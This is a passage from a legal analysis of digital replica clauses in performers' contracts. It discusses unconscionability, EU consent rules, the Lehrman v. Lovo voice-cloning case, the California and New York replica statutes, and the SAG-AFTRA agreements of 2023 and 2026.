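Denning's rule fits the actor with the rider well, because she has no adviser, she needs the work and the terms are very unfair. But senior judges rejected the rule. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), the Privy Council thought that a general rule against exploiting a dominant position was unnecessary and would make the law uncertain. In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), Lord Scarman doubted that English law needed a general principle of relief against inequality of bargaining power, because Parliament had taken on the task through particular statutes. On this view a performer should look to legislation, and if no statute covers her kind of contract, she has only the older, narrower doctrines.

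Canada's Supreme Court went the other way in *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020), holding that a contract is unconscionable if there is inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain results. A driver had clicked on terms that required him to pay about US$14,500 to begin an arbitration in the Netherlands. The court did not require proof that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him. Canadian courts do not seem to have found this test unworkable, but it does not allow them to void a contract for inequality alone.

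### "Freely given" consent in European Union law

An actor's face and voice are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, because they identify her. A company needs a legal basis to process them. If that basis is consent, it must be specific, informed and freely given. The regulation's preamble adds that consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, with public authorities as the main example.

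The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, extended this to employers in its 2020 guidelines. Employees can seldom refuse consent without fearing consequences, so the board thinks that employers should rarely rely on it. In one of its examples, an employer may ask staff for consent to appear in the background of an office video, provided that those who refuse suffer no penalty and get an equivalent desk elsewhere. For an actor who refuses a replica, the equivalent would be the same part at the same pay.

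The regulation also requires close attention to whether a company has made a contract conditional on consent to data processing that the contract does not need. In a 2023 case about Facebook's demand for its users' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominance does not by itself rule out valid consent but is an important factor, and that the company must prove that users consented freely. Users had to be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service altogether.

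The actor's consent under the rider fails these standards because she loses the job if she refuses, and filming her scene does not require a licence for other projects. Most performers are freelancers, but the test depends on the actual imbalance between the parties, so a studio cannot easily avoid it by calling an actor a contractor.

The studio can also avoid the test by relying on a legal basis other than consent. If a film's script calls for a younger version of the actor, the replica may be necessary to perform her contract, and the studio then needs no separate consent under data protection law. For further uses it might claim a "legitimate interest", which a regulator would weigh against hers. Member states must also make exemptions for artistic expression where necessary to reconcile it with data protection, and the scope of these exemptions varies by country. The regulation applies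 to productions run by EU companies but not to most American shoots, and it does not protect dead performers.

Unlike unconscionability, data protection law lets a regulator fine a company for unlawful processing, and an actor can complain to the regulator without paying for a lawsuit. But the regulator does not decide whether her fee was fair.

### The rider, clause by clause

*Williams*, *Armendariz* and *Buchwald* concerned credit, arbitration and accounting, so applying them to an actor's likeness requires an analogy, and the results vary by clause.

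| Part of the rider | Unconscionability in California | Restraint of trade in England | "Freely given" consent in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to be scanned | Likely to stand if the film needs a scan | Does not apply | Fails if refusing costs her the job, but the studio may have another legal basis |
| "Any project, in any medium" | Open to attack, since the studio has no evident need for it | Applies only if the licence is exclusive | Fails, as it is neither specific nor necessary |
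| "In perpetuity" | Open to attack, especially with "any project" | Would make an exclusive licence hard to justify | Fails, and she may withdraw consent |
| "Full payment" | Open to attack if she would earn the same without the rider | Counts against an exclusive licence | No test of price |

Under California law, the actor in the one-day part has a strong case for procedural unconscionability because of when and how the studio presented the rider. On substance, the rider's weakest part is the phrase "any project". The hold-up argument does not justify that phrase, and under *Armendariz* the studio would have to show some other business need for it.

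The studio has two good answers. The licence is not exclusive, and a court judges the contract as it stood at signing, when the scan of an unknown actor was probably worth very little. The price will look much worse if the studio uses her replica in a hit ten years later. Her best reply is that the studio took all of the replica's uncertain future value.

Judges also compare a contract's terms with industry practice. Since 2023, union film agreements have required a description of each use, which suggests that the industry can work without clauses allowing use in "any project". However, broad and perpetual grants are ordinary in the talent-show releases that Rothman examined, so a comparison with those releases would favor the company defending such a clause.

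The background actor may have an even better procedural case, particularly if she had to sign the voucher to collect wages she had already earned. But her scan is probably worth very little, and a judge might not find its loss shocking. The sliding scale helps her because strong evidence of oppression reduces how harsh the term must be, but the term itself must still be somewhat unfair.

Californian courts have applied *Armendariz* beyond employees to any similar imbalance of power, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. This could cover the freelance voice actor. But she saw the client's terms at home before accepting and could have taken another job, so the procedural unfairness is slight unless the client buried the clause. She would therefore need to show very harsh terms, such as a right for the client to sell her cloned voice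 to her other clients without paying her again.

A voice actor who granted "all uses" before cloning was practical is in a better position, because she could say that a synthetic voice lay outside her reasonable expectations. Mundy-Jackson goes further, arguing that courts should doubt any licence signed without full thought of generative AI, and should not enforce contractual replica rights until legislatures give more guidance. He also thinks that courts, which will not order an unwilling actor to perform, should not let a studio get the same performance from a computer. The comparison is imperfect because the replica does not force the actor to work, but it does make her appear to say things she would refuse to say.

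A star whose lawyer could change the replica rider has almost no case. If she signed it unedited for an enormous fee, her nearest precedents are the claims brought by the producers of *Batman* and by George Michael, which both failed. She might do better under EU law if her consent was too vague, but not because bargaining power was unequal.

### A remedy after the event

A performer usually learns of a replica when she sees it, and by then the harm may be done. Unconscionability is traditionally a defence that a buyer like Williams raises when the stronger side sues. A studio with a finished scan has no reason to sue, because it can simply make the film. The actor must sue for violation of her right of publicity, wait for the studio to produce the rider as proof of consent, and then argue that the rider is unconscionable. *Unconscionability as a Sword*, a California Law Review note, argues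 that courts should let people sue on unconscionability directly. It reports that the state's Supreme Court already lets consumers do this under unfair competition law. Suing that way would save the actor some steps if a court found that the law protected her, but she would still need a lawyer.

Litigation is too expensive for most of these claims. O'Donnell, Buchwald's lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that the case took a year of research and cost more than a million dollars, which Buchwald was willing to pay. An actor working for scale cannot spend that much to dispute a day's scan. Background actors who signed the same voucher might share the expense, unless the voucher also bars group claims or requires each of them to go to private arbitration.

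A performer's win in court may not change the contracts studios write. Under a 1979 California statute, a judge who finds a clause unconscionable can refuse to enforce the contract, strike the clause or limit its effect. If the judge merely strikes "any project", the studio keeps the scan and the right to use it in the film, which a fair rider would have given it anyway. The studio has then lost nothing by asking for more, and it keeps the broader rights from every performer who never sued. The court in *Armendariz* saw this danger in employers' contracts and let courts throw out an agreement when unfairness runs through it. In *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024), the same court sent a case back for the lower court to reconsider whether it could remove the bad terms and keep the rest, so employers still cannot be sure which outcome to expect.

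Schmitz (2006), in *Embracing Unconscionability's Safety Net Function*, argues that the doctrine has to be flexible and sensitive to context to protect people from unfair contracts, although critics consider it too vague to guide anyone. Replica clauses lend her argument some support, because lawyers can draft around a precise rule and a statute that names current cloning methods may not cover later ones. A judge applying unconscionability can still ask how the studio obtained the clause and why it needed it. The judge can also uphold a perpetual licence that a retiring star sold for a good price, which a blanket ban would forbid.

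But that flexibility is most useful to a judge who has all the facts and months to consider them, while an actor on set has a few minutes and nobody can tell her whether a court would enforce the clause. De Havilland only had to show that seven calendar years had passed, whereas an actor relying on unconscionability would have to prove what happened when she signed, how harsh the terms were and what the studio's business needed. Even if she proves this and the judge strikes out "any project", someone must still decide which projects she did agree to.

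## How specific consent must be

If an actor agrees to a scan for one film and the studio later puts her replica in an advertisement, the dispute is about the scope of her consent, meaning which uses it covered. Courts usually decide scope by reading the contract, while the moral question is what she understood herself to be permitting. The two answers can differ widely when the contract is old or broadly worded, or when the person who offered it misdescribed the job.

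### Media "now known or hereafter devised"

Entertainment lawyers have long drafted contracts to cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. In *Clone Wars*, a law firm's talk on replicas in advertising, Murphy (2026) gives a typical clause and calls it a "moonshot". It gives the client unlimited use of the performer's voice, likeness and performance, altered however the client chooses, "in any and all media now known or hereafter devised". Murphy says clients often don't know what they want when a project begins, so their lawyers ask for everything.

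Courts have interpreted such wording in disputes over whether older licences cover newer technology. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the owner of a song had licensed it in 1969 for a film that the studio could show in cinemas and on television. A federal appeals court held that the licence did not cover videocassettes. The licence reserved every right that it did not expressly grant, and in 1969 the owner could hardly have had home video in mind. Broader wording led to the opposite result in *Platinum Record v. Lucasfilm* (1983). The licence for songs in *American Graffiti* allowed the studio to exhibit the film "by any means or methods now or hereafter known", and a federal trial court held that this included videocassettes, whether or not the parties had foreseen them.

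In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998), the Second Circuit said that a party that wants an exception to the reasonable meaning of a licence has to negotiate for one. Igor Stravinsky had licensed *The Rite of Spring* for the film *Fantasia* in 1939 for $6,000, and his publisher sued when Disney sold the film on video half a century later. The judges thought the most reasonable reading of the licence included video. The rule favours neither side in principle, but an actor who can't negotiate has no way to get an exception.

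Even so, these cases give a studio limited help with replicas, because they concerned the same song in the same film, sold in a new format. "Hereafter devised" describes the media, so an actor can argue that it lets a studio stream her old scene on a future device but not make a new scene with her in it. That argument is good against a clause that covers only her recorded performance. It is weaker against Murphy's sample, which adds her voice and likeness and lets the client alter them, and weaker still against the rider, which expressly covers a replica in "any project".

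Video games raised the question of how specific consent must be before AI did. In *Ahn v. Midway* (1997), a federal court in Illinois let a company reuse martial artists' performances from one version of a game in another without asking them again. The band No Doubt had more success against Activision, which had permission to put digital versions of the band in a music game but let players make them perform other artists' songs. Rothman (2026) explains in *Reframing Deepfakes* that the band's publicity claim went ahead because the company had exceeded the limits in its contracts. Rothman counts this as one of the few cases that favored performers.

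### What Lovo told two voice actors

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the two voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, also had limits to enforce, because each had asked what the recordings were for. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the judge's ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, sets out the facts as the actors allege them, which a judge has to assume are true at that stage.

Both actors sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to read scripts for research that would be internal and academic. Before delivering the files, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the company would not use the scripts for anything else and confirmation that it would not rearrange them. Lovo paid him $1,200.

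Sage had received a similar message in October 2019 from a user who, the actors say, was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. He told her that these were test scripts for radio advertisements, that the company would use them only internally, and that they "will not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that nobody would broadcast them, and he repeated what he had said. She was paid $400.

In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". They say Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo told their lawyer that its use of the recordings was "fully permissioned", that the voices sold very little, and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that it removed them.

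Lovo claimed permission under Fiverr's standard terms, which let the buyer of a voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose" except in commercials. Commercial use requires an extra payment, which Lovo had not made. Oetken found it plausible that the messages between the actors and Lovo overrode those terms and allowed only narrow uses. He also held that messages sent under screen names could form a binding written contract. The contract claims therefore survived in July 2025, but they depend on the two actors having asked in those messages how their recordings would be used. An actor who took the same job without asking would have had only the standard terms.

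The actors' other main claim, under New York's Civil Rights Law, did not depend on what they had asked. The law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that it did not protect the living against digital replicas, because the legislature had mentioned replicas only in a 2021 amendment about the dead. Oetken disagreed because the state's courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images of living people, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. He added that cloning might be even more harmful than older kinds of appropriation, because a short audio sample is enough to make a voice that can be used to say anything, with no time limit.

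He also declined to dismiss the claim as too late. People have one year to sue after the first publication, which would bar claims by many performers who learn about a clone by chance. But republishing the material can restart the year, and Lovo's software kept producing new clips.

Two smaller claims also survived. One was that Lovo misled its subscribers by selling them full commercial rights to the voices, which it could not give. The other was that it infringed Sage's copyright by playing part of her actual recording to investors.

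Copyright did not protect her voice itself. The federal statute allows imitation of the sounds in a recording, however close, so the actors could not claim that the clones were infringing copies. Oetken also dismissed their claim over training because they had not explained what training is or how it copied their work, but he let them try again. He rejected most of their trademark arguments.

The two actors' fraud claim against Lovo failed for two reasons. Under New York law, breaking a promise that is a term of the contract is a breach of contract, not fraud, even if the person who made it never meant to keep it. Fraud damages there also cover only out-of-pocket losses, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. So a client that lies about what a recording is for may owe no more than one that changes its mind later.

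The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, and Lovo again asked for dismissal. Before the hearing, on 27 May 2026, the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. In its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo told the court that the filing automatically halted the case, and Oetken stayed it the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate is too small to include much for claims by every actor whose voice Lovo may have cloned. No court has decided whether Lovo had the permission it claimed.

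### Voices passed on to someone else

In several similar disputes, the company that used the voice had not hired the performer. Greg Marston's 2005 contract with IBM covered recordings that he has said were for a satellite navigation system. The contract gave IBM the rights to his voice in perpetuity, including the right to sell them on. In 2023 he found a clone of his voice, named "Connor", on another company's website. Marston's position is worse than Lehrman's because his contract contained no narrow promise that he could enforce.

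Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, said she had recorded thousands of sentences in 2018 for a Chinese research institute and understood that they would be used for translation. TikTok later used her voice to read users' captions aloud. She sued TikTok's parent company in 2021 and settled the same year. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice artist, recorded for the speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and believed the work was for uses such as accessibility and online learning. In 2025 she discovered that ScotRail, Scotland's train operator, was using a synthetic voice based on hers for announcements. ReadSpeaker maintained it had addressed her concerns, and ScotRail later said it would replace the voice.

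A contract usually binds only the people who made it. Standing had no contract with TikTok, and Potter had none with ScotRail, so each had to rely on public pressure or on rights that don't depend on a contract, such as publicity or data protection rights. Public pressure worked fairly well against ScotRail but would probably work less well against a small, little-known software company.

Courts have given little guidance on any of this because many of the disputes end early. Voice actors who sued the cloning company ElevenLabs in 2024 settled in November 2025 without a ruling. Newer suits concern voices that performers say they never licensed for AI. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss former radio host David Greene's case over a voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Book narrators have also sued Google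 and Meta for using their voices to develop AI, and both companies were seeking dismissal in August 2026 (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

### Authorised on paper

Rothman calls cases like Marston's "deceptively-authorized" deepfakes. She sorts fakes of real people by whether the person depicted authorised them and whether they deceive the public, and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to fakes that are authorised only in a legal sense. In some of these, a person agreed to one recording and a company reused it in another context. In others, somebody else owns or controls the person's name, likeness or voice, as under the talent-show releases. Either way, the person depicted suffers the same harm as if nobody had asked her. Rothman adds that the public will presumably be misled too, since listeners assume that people have agreed to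 the use of their voices.

The category is useful because it stops a company from settling the dispute just by producing a signature. Rothman's main example fits it less well. She writes that Lovo created its first clones with the actors' authorisation. But on the facts Oetken set out, the actors agreed to record scripts for research and radio tests, and say they didn't know what speech synthesis was. If that is true, those clones were unauthorised, and Marston, who signed a contract broad enough to cover a clone, is the better example.

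It is also unclear what approving a "specific use" means. Rothman gives the app Speechify as an example of authorised replicas. It has agreements with Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow to read aloud in their cloned voices. Its users supply the texts, so neither performer can have approved each one. They presumably approved a kind of use, reading aloud for a listener who knows that the voice is a clone, and that seems to be enough. So consent can be specific without covering every sentence in advance. The rider fails this test because "any project, in any medium" doesn't identify a kind of use.

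### Three statutes with the same test

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on replica clauses in contracts for personal or professional services. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) added section 927 to the state's Labor Code. New York's law is section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, and Illinois's is 815 ILCS 550/10. Murphy treats the three laws as one test with three conditions. Under both the California and New York laws, a clause fails only if it "meets all" of the conditions.

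The first condition is that the clause allows a replica "in place of work the individual would otherwise have performed in person". Because this depends on what the clause allows, a studio with a clause covering "any project" can't easily avoid the condition by showing that one particular use replaced none of the performer's work. A narrow clause might avoid it, such as one that allows a replica only to show the actor as a child, in scenes she would not have played anyway.

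The next condition is that the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An exception covers uses consistent with both the terms of the performer's contract and the fundamental character of what the studio recorded. A studio could probably rely on it to have a replica finish a line in a scene the performer already shot. Murphy considers the exception narrow, and would ask whether the replica is doing the type of work the performer agreed to do, in keeping with the tone, style and purpose of the original footage.

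Neither statute's text defines "reasonably specific". Murphy illustrates the range with four descriptions of a toothpaste mascot. The most detailed has the mascot riding a giant toothbrush through space, shouting a slogan and dodging asteroids shaped like cavities. The vaguest places it "in various fictional settings", which would allow almost anything an advertiser would want. Nobody knows how specific a court would require the description to be. Murphy suggests that judges might look to the union's commercials contract, which requires a similar description and gives examples.

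The last condition is that the performer lacked a certain kind of representation. In California, a lawyer counts only if the lawyer negotiated the licence of the performer's replica rights and the commercial terms appear clearly and conspicuously in a document the performer signed or initialled. An agent who is not a lawyer would not count. A union counts if it represents people who do this work and its agreement expressly addresses replicas.

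New York's version of this condition, as FindLaw reproduces it, contains a double negative. Read literally, it applies only if the performer had no lawyer and the terms were also unclear, so a company could argue that clear terms are enough even without a lawyer. Murphy's summary treats New York's law as having the same meaning as California's. That reading makes more sense, because otherwise a contract could satisfy the law by printing "any project" in bold type, which is the kind of wording the law is meant to prevent.

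If a clause does allow a replica to replace the performer's work, the other two conditions combine like this:

| What the clause contains | No qualifying lawyer or union | Qualifying lawyer or union |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonably specific description | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| No such description, but the use fits her contract and the footage | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| No such description, and the use goes further | Unenforceable for the new performance | Enforceable |

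"Enforceable" here means only that these statutes do not defeat the clause. A judge could still find it unconscionable. Either a specific description or help from a lawyer or a union can be enough to make a clause enforceable in this sense.

Rothman objects that section 927 does not require the person depicted to approve specific uses, and that it lets a union authorise replicas of members without consulting them individually. The table supports her objection, since the contracts in five of its six cells are enforceable. The statute's defenders could reply that the worst abuse happens in the remaining cell, where someone signs a vague clause without representation.

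California's law applies to any new performance recorded on or after 1 January 2025, whenever the performer signed, so it reaches some old contracts. But its definition of a replica excludes sampling and remixing authorised by the copyright holder, which preserves reuses like the one in *Laws v. Sony Music*. It also covers only replicas that are readily identifiable as the performer, so it gives her no control over a general speech model that learns from her recordings and then generates other voices. The law sets no damages. A performer whose clause fails under the statute still has to sue over the replica, though the studio can no longer use the clause to prove consent.

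### The rider under the statutes

If the actor in the one-day part has no lawyer and no union agreement covering replicas, the rider falls into the table's one unenforceable cell. The studio could still use her replica in the film she was hired for, so far as the use fits her contract and the footage, but it could not rely on the rider to put her in another film. She might win a similar result by pleading unconscionability, but this case is much easier to prove. A judge needs to know whether the document described the uses and whether a qualifying lawyer or union represented her. She does not have to show that anyone hurried her or that the terms were harsh.

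On a union production, the statutes would not void the rider, because the union's agreement expressly addresses replicas. She would rely instead on that agreement, which has its own rule on how the use must be described.

The star, by contrast, had a lawyer negotiate her contract, so these statutes would enforce even the unedited rider against her if its commercial terms were clear. Murphy infers from the difference in wording that performers with lawyers can agree to broader uses with less description. That seems right for performers who can refuse the clause.

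A non-union background actor appears to be in the same position as the unrepresented day player, but her likeness in a crowd may not meet the legal definition of a replica. Under California's statute, a face in the fourth row of a stadium is a replica of her only if it is "readily identifiable" as hers, and it may not be. New York's test is whether a layperson could readily tell the simulation from her real likeness, which could be just as hard to apply to a blurred figure in a crowd. The studio can therefore reuse extras most freely in crowd shots, where it would otherwise have to hire the most of them.

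The statutes help the non-union voice actor most, because many clients' standard terms cover "all uses" and she usually has no lawyer. But her client can fix the clause without giving anything up. Suppose the new version states that the client will clone her voice and offer it in a text-to-speech service, where customers may use it to read any text. A court might well find that reasonably specific. She would then know that the client will be selling a service that competes with her, but the clause would probably be enforceable.

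### What a description changes

A good description lets a performer put a rough price on the clause, compare it with other offers, or show it to a more experienced colleague. Marston and the others might have refused or asked for more if they had known what would happen. If the client breaks its word, the description gives her a definite promise to sue on, as the messages on Fiverr did for Lehrman and Sage.

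Requiring specific consent does little for a performer who already understands the clause and cannot afford to refuse it. Suppose an actor is offered a one-day part at scale with a rider allowing unlimited use of her replica. The rider costs her $800, but she signs because the job still leaves her better off than working elsewhere. If the law required the rider to describe the permitted uses, the producer might list fifteen that together would cost her $700. She would still sign, and would be better informed and $100 better off.

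Producers have good reason to list many uses in a consent clause. Murphy advises advertisers to be as specific as possible and to consider an exhibit containing "the kitchen sink of potential uses". A list of fifty uses may satisfy the statutes as well as a list of one, but a performer reading it on the morning of a shoot would hardly find it easier to take in than "any project". Receiving the clause early would help her more than a longer list, though few workers in Starr and colleagues' survey of noncompetes negotiated even when they had early notice. The replica statutes do not specify when a performer must receive the clause.

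A description of how a replica will be used gives a performer real bargaining power only if it is narrow enough that the studio must ask her again for other uses. If she has agreed to one film and the studio wants her replica in a sequel, she can refuse and lose only the fee for that use. By then she may be better known, and the studio may have no good substitute for a face the audience already recognises. Her position is then much stronger than it was when she first consented, when refusing could have lost her the part. But a studio can weaken it again by making her next job depend on her agreeing.

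New York's Fashion Workers Act, which protects models, requires more than the replica-contract statute. According to Murphy, a client must get a model's clear written consent to create or use her replica, and the consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. This applies even if the model has a lawyer or a union. Under this rule, the client could not rely on the rider's "full payment" term and would have to state a rate of pay for the replica. The rule sets no minimum, however, so a token sum would satisfy it.

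The exceptions for lawyers and unions seem meant to address unequal power as well as unequal information, on the theory that a performer with an adviser can protect herself. Murphy suggests that advertisers encourage an unrepresented performer to hire a lawyer, and perhaps pay for one. That lawyer could explain the clause to the voice actor and might get the worst of it removed. But if the client refuses to change the clause, she has the same choice as before, and a vague clause may now be enforceable against her because she had a lawyer. A union is in a stronger position because it can refuse on behalf of thousands of performers at once. The statutes require only that its agreement "expressly" address replicas, though, so a member's protection depends on what the union managed to negotiate.

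## Collective consent in the union agreements since the 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA won its replica rules in a strike that lasted 118 days, from July to November 2023. When the union called the strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told reporters that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day, own the scans, and use them in any project forever without asking or paying the actors again. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios, called this false. It said its proposal at the time allowed a studio to use a replica only in the film that had employed the background actor, and required the actor's consent and a minimum payment for any other use.

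The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although the word "current" leaves open the possibility of an earlier, harsher proposal. Crabtree-Ireland described terms close to those in the example rider, with one day's pay covering use in every future project. The studios' version was much narrower, but it could still reduce work on the same film, because a scan made in one day can fill crowd scenes that would have employed the same person for a week. GZERO Media's *Deal struck for digital Hollywood* noted that background actors had the most to fear.

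### What the 2023 agreement required

The deal allows replicas on conditions that depend on the kind of replica. It "does not block AI", Crabtree-Ireland said in eNCA's *Actors union explains AI guardrails in strike deal*. According to *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, a producer who used an employment-based replica had to pay at least what the performer would have earned by doing the work in person, whereas the producer and performer could agree on any price for an independently created one. A studio cannot avoid that minimum by keeping a scan for a few years, because a replica first made for a particular film remains employment-based, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Digital Replicas* (2024).

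A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, however long ago she was cast. An actor who signed her contract a month earlier may first hear of the scan two days before it, when she already has the part and the producer has little time to replace her.

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that the terms of the request must also stand out, for example in a separate rider or in capital letters, and that the performer must sign or initial them separately. This rule would probably have helped the voice actor who discovered only afterwards that an exhibit to an audiobook contract allowed voice replication.

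For a television series, the "reasonably specific description" of a replica's use must identify each episode and what the replica will do in it. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* noted that the phrase appears five times in the replica and alteration parts of the union's summary, and called it vague. The union told worried members it was confident that an arbitrator would expect a specific description, and asked them to report any that seemed inadequate. The union's help may matter more than the wording, because a member can ask the union to pursue a vague clause, while an actor who relies on the California or New York statute has to bring her own lawsuit.

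The union also applies the rule on new consent to old scans. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024) states that any new use of a scan producers made before the agreement requires the actor's informed consent, even if fine print had already granted it.

Some uses need no consent. Producers may adjust a performance for purposes such as continuity, noise, timing or pitch, and may make "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". They may also use independently created replicas without consent where the First Amendment's protection of free speech would apply, including in satire, criticism, docudrama and biography. A producer might therefore use a replica of a well-known actor in a film about her life without asking her. The 2023 agreement also let producers dub a performance into another language with a replica of the actor's own voice, which the union defended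 as an extension of existing dubbing rules.

The main protection for background actors is a rule against replacing them with replicas. The agreement already required producers to hire a minimum number of union background actors for each shooting day, and replicas do not count towards it. One member feared that she would get a day's pay for being scanned and nothing for the use of the scan. SAG-AFTRA told her that a producer may not use her replica to avoid hiring her, and must still employ her for a week if it would otherwise have done so. It is difficult to prove what a producer would have done, because a director who planned the crowd scene around replicas from the start can say that the production never intended to hire anyone for a week.

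After a performer dies, the producer must ask her authorised representative, usually her estate, for any consent it still needs. If the producer cannot find a representative, it may ask the union. Some members disliked giving the union that role, but the union replied that most performers would otherwise have less protection, because even California's posthumous right of publicity does little to limit films. The agreement also lets a performer's consent continue after her death unless she limited it.

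### The refusal-to-hire problem

These conditions govern how a producer asks for consent. Members also wanted to know whether a producer could refuse to hire them if they declined. "The short answer is yes," the union wrote, because producers have always been free to reject anyone for any lawful reason.

Opponents of the deal had reached the same conclusion and thought this ruined the consent rules. One statement, published in Screen Daily during the ratification vote, called the deal "a Faustian bargain" and warned that every future contract might make members' consent to AI a condition of employment. In a statement printed by Bleeding Cool, the actor Matthew Modine thanked the negotiators and said he would vote no. DLA Piper's lawyers, who had no side in the dispute, also found nothing in the agreement to stop producers from requiring scans.

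The union replied that producers had already required scans before 2023, only less openly, and that an actor would now know in advance and could decide whether she wanted the job. The union and its critics use different baselines from Nozick: the union compares the agreement with what usually happens, while the critics compare it with what ought to happen. The union shows that the agreement did not leave an actor who refuses a scan any worse off, but this doesn't settle whether producers should be free to insist on scans.

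How much the agreement improves an actor's consent depends on what was wrong with that consent before. Wertheimer's objection to a rider presented on the morning of the shoot no longer applies if the producer discloses the scan when it offers the part. Olsaretti's objection still applies, because two days' notice doesn't give an actor an acceptable alternative to the job.

The agreement does, however, reduce what a producer can get by insisting. Before 2023, an actor who gave in could lose control of her likeness in every later project. Under the agreement, she permits a described use in a known picture, at the rate she would have earned in person, and the studio must ask her again for anything more. Requiring a scan is then closer to requiring an actor to ride a horse for a role. Film contracts treat nude scenes in much the same way: a producer may cast only actors who are willing to do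 them, but must give notice and get written consent. The critics' objection remains strong for an actor who cannot accept the replica itself, for example because she thinks that nobody should perform in her place, since she can keep to that principle only by giving up parts.

The union could have asked for a rule against penalising refusal. It explained that federal labour law separates mandatory subjects of bargaining, which affect wages, hours and working conditions, from permissive ones, which the parties may discuss only if both agree, and that AI falls partly under each. This helps explain why the union did not seek a complete ban on AI. It explains the missing rule on refusal less well, because the union maintains that the use of a performer's replica is a mandatory subject.

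Proof would be a more serious obstacle, because casting depends on taste and a producer who drops an actor for declining a scan can say that someone else read the part better. A rule could still work where the evidence is clear, as when the producer has already signed the actor. It would also deter producers from writing a demand for a scan into a casting notice. It is hard to measure how many parts actors lose this way, because casting offices seldom give reasons.

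### What changed in 2026

The agreement that took effect on 1 July 2026 leaves producers free to refuse. It requires an "articulable business reason" for a scan, but this matters only if someone asks for the reason. An actor who asks might learn that the script has a dangerous stunt, or that the studio scans everyone in case the scans are useful later, which would be hard to defend. The union can examine the reason in a dispute, but the rule does less for an actor who is afraid that asking will mark her as difficult.

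The other changes mostly close gaps in the 2023 terms. The clause on "no scan" replicas was needed because the older definition of an employment-based replica referred to the performer's physical participation, so a producer could argue that the stricter rules did not cover replicas made without a scan. Independently created replicas now have a minimum price. According to the Association of Talent Agents, this is the day performer's rate, and the performer also earns residuals, the payments for later showings, if a live actor would have earned them for the same performance. A producer can therefore no longer save money by licensing a little-known actor's ready-made replica for less than the actor's pay for a day's work.

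Producers will need consent to dub a performance with a replica, but only for pictures that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027. They may give access to replicas only to people with a legitimate business need, and may not show a child's replica nude or in a simulated sex scene.

The rule on transfers addresses a problem that Greg Marston and Bev Standing faced when companies they had never dealt with used their voices. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for the performer's protections unless the buyer promises in writing to honour them, including by submitting to arbitration, and the union accepts that the buyer can pay. The union has 21 days to answer and may not refuse unreasonably. A performer therefore always has a company to bring a claim against, even when she has no contract with the one that holds her scan.

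The ban on using replicas during a strike protects the union's bargaining power. Without it, a studio that could finish its films with replicas would lose less by letting a strike continue, so every scan would weaken performers in the next negotiation.

Rules on synthetic performers also affect how much a producer loses when an actor refuses a replica. Since 2023, a producer has had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. In 2026 the AMPTP's members agreed that they do not intend to give one a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that the producer must show this value over both a live actor and a replica of a real one. The agreement does not define the phrase, but an arbitrator can award more than the pay a human would have received. A studio therefore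 cannot freely replace an actor who refuses a replica with a synthetic performer, though it can still hire another actor who agrees to be scanned.

### Commercials and video games

Advertisers and game companies negotiate separately, and their contracts with the union differ from the film agreement. For commercials, the 48-hour notice applies to the use of a replica as well as its creation, according to DLA Piper (2025). The minimum fee is also higher than in film, where a producer owes only what the performer would have earned in person. An advertiser that uses a replica therefore saves on studio time but pays the performer more. The union reached the commercials deal without a strike, and members approved it by 96.90 per cent to 3.10 per cent, according to SAG-AFTRA.

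Game companies held out much longer, and performers struck for almost a year before the two sides reached a tentative deal (Michigan Public, *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike*, June 2025). The terms the union announced included consent and disclosure requirements for replicas, and a right for performers to suspend consent to new material during a strike. The later film agreement instead puts the duty on the producer, so an actor who fears for her next job does not have to send a notice suspending consent.

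### Why a union can get what one actor cannot

The bargaining formula shows why the studios would accept these limits from a union after refusing them to individuals. In the earlier example, a hundred actors wanted a one-day part worth $5,000 to the producer, and none could ask for more than the $200 she could earn elsewhere.

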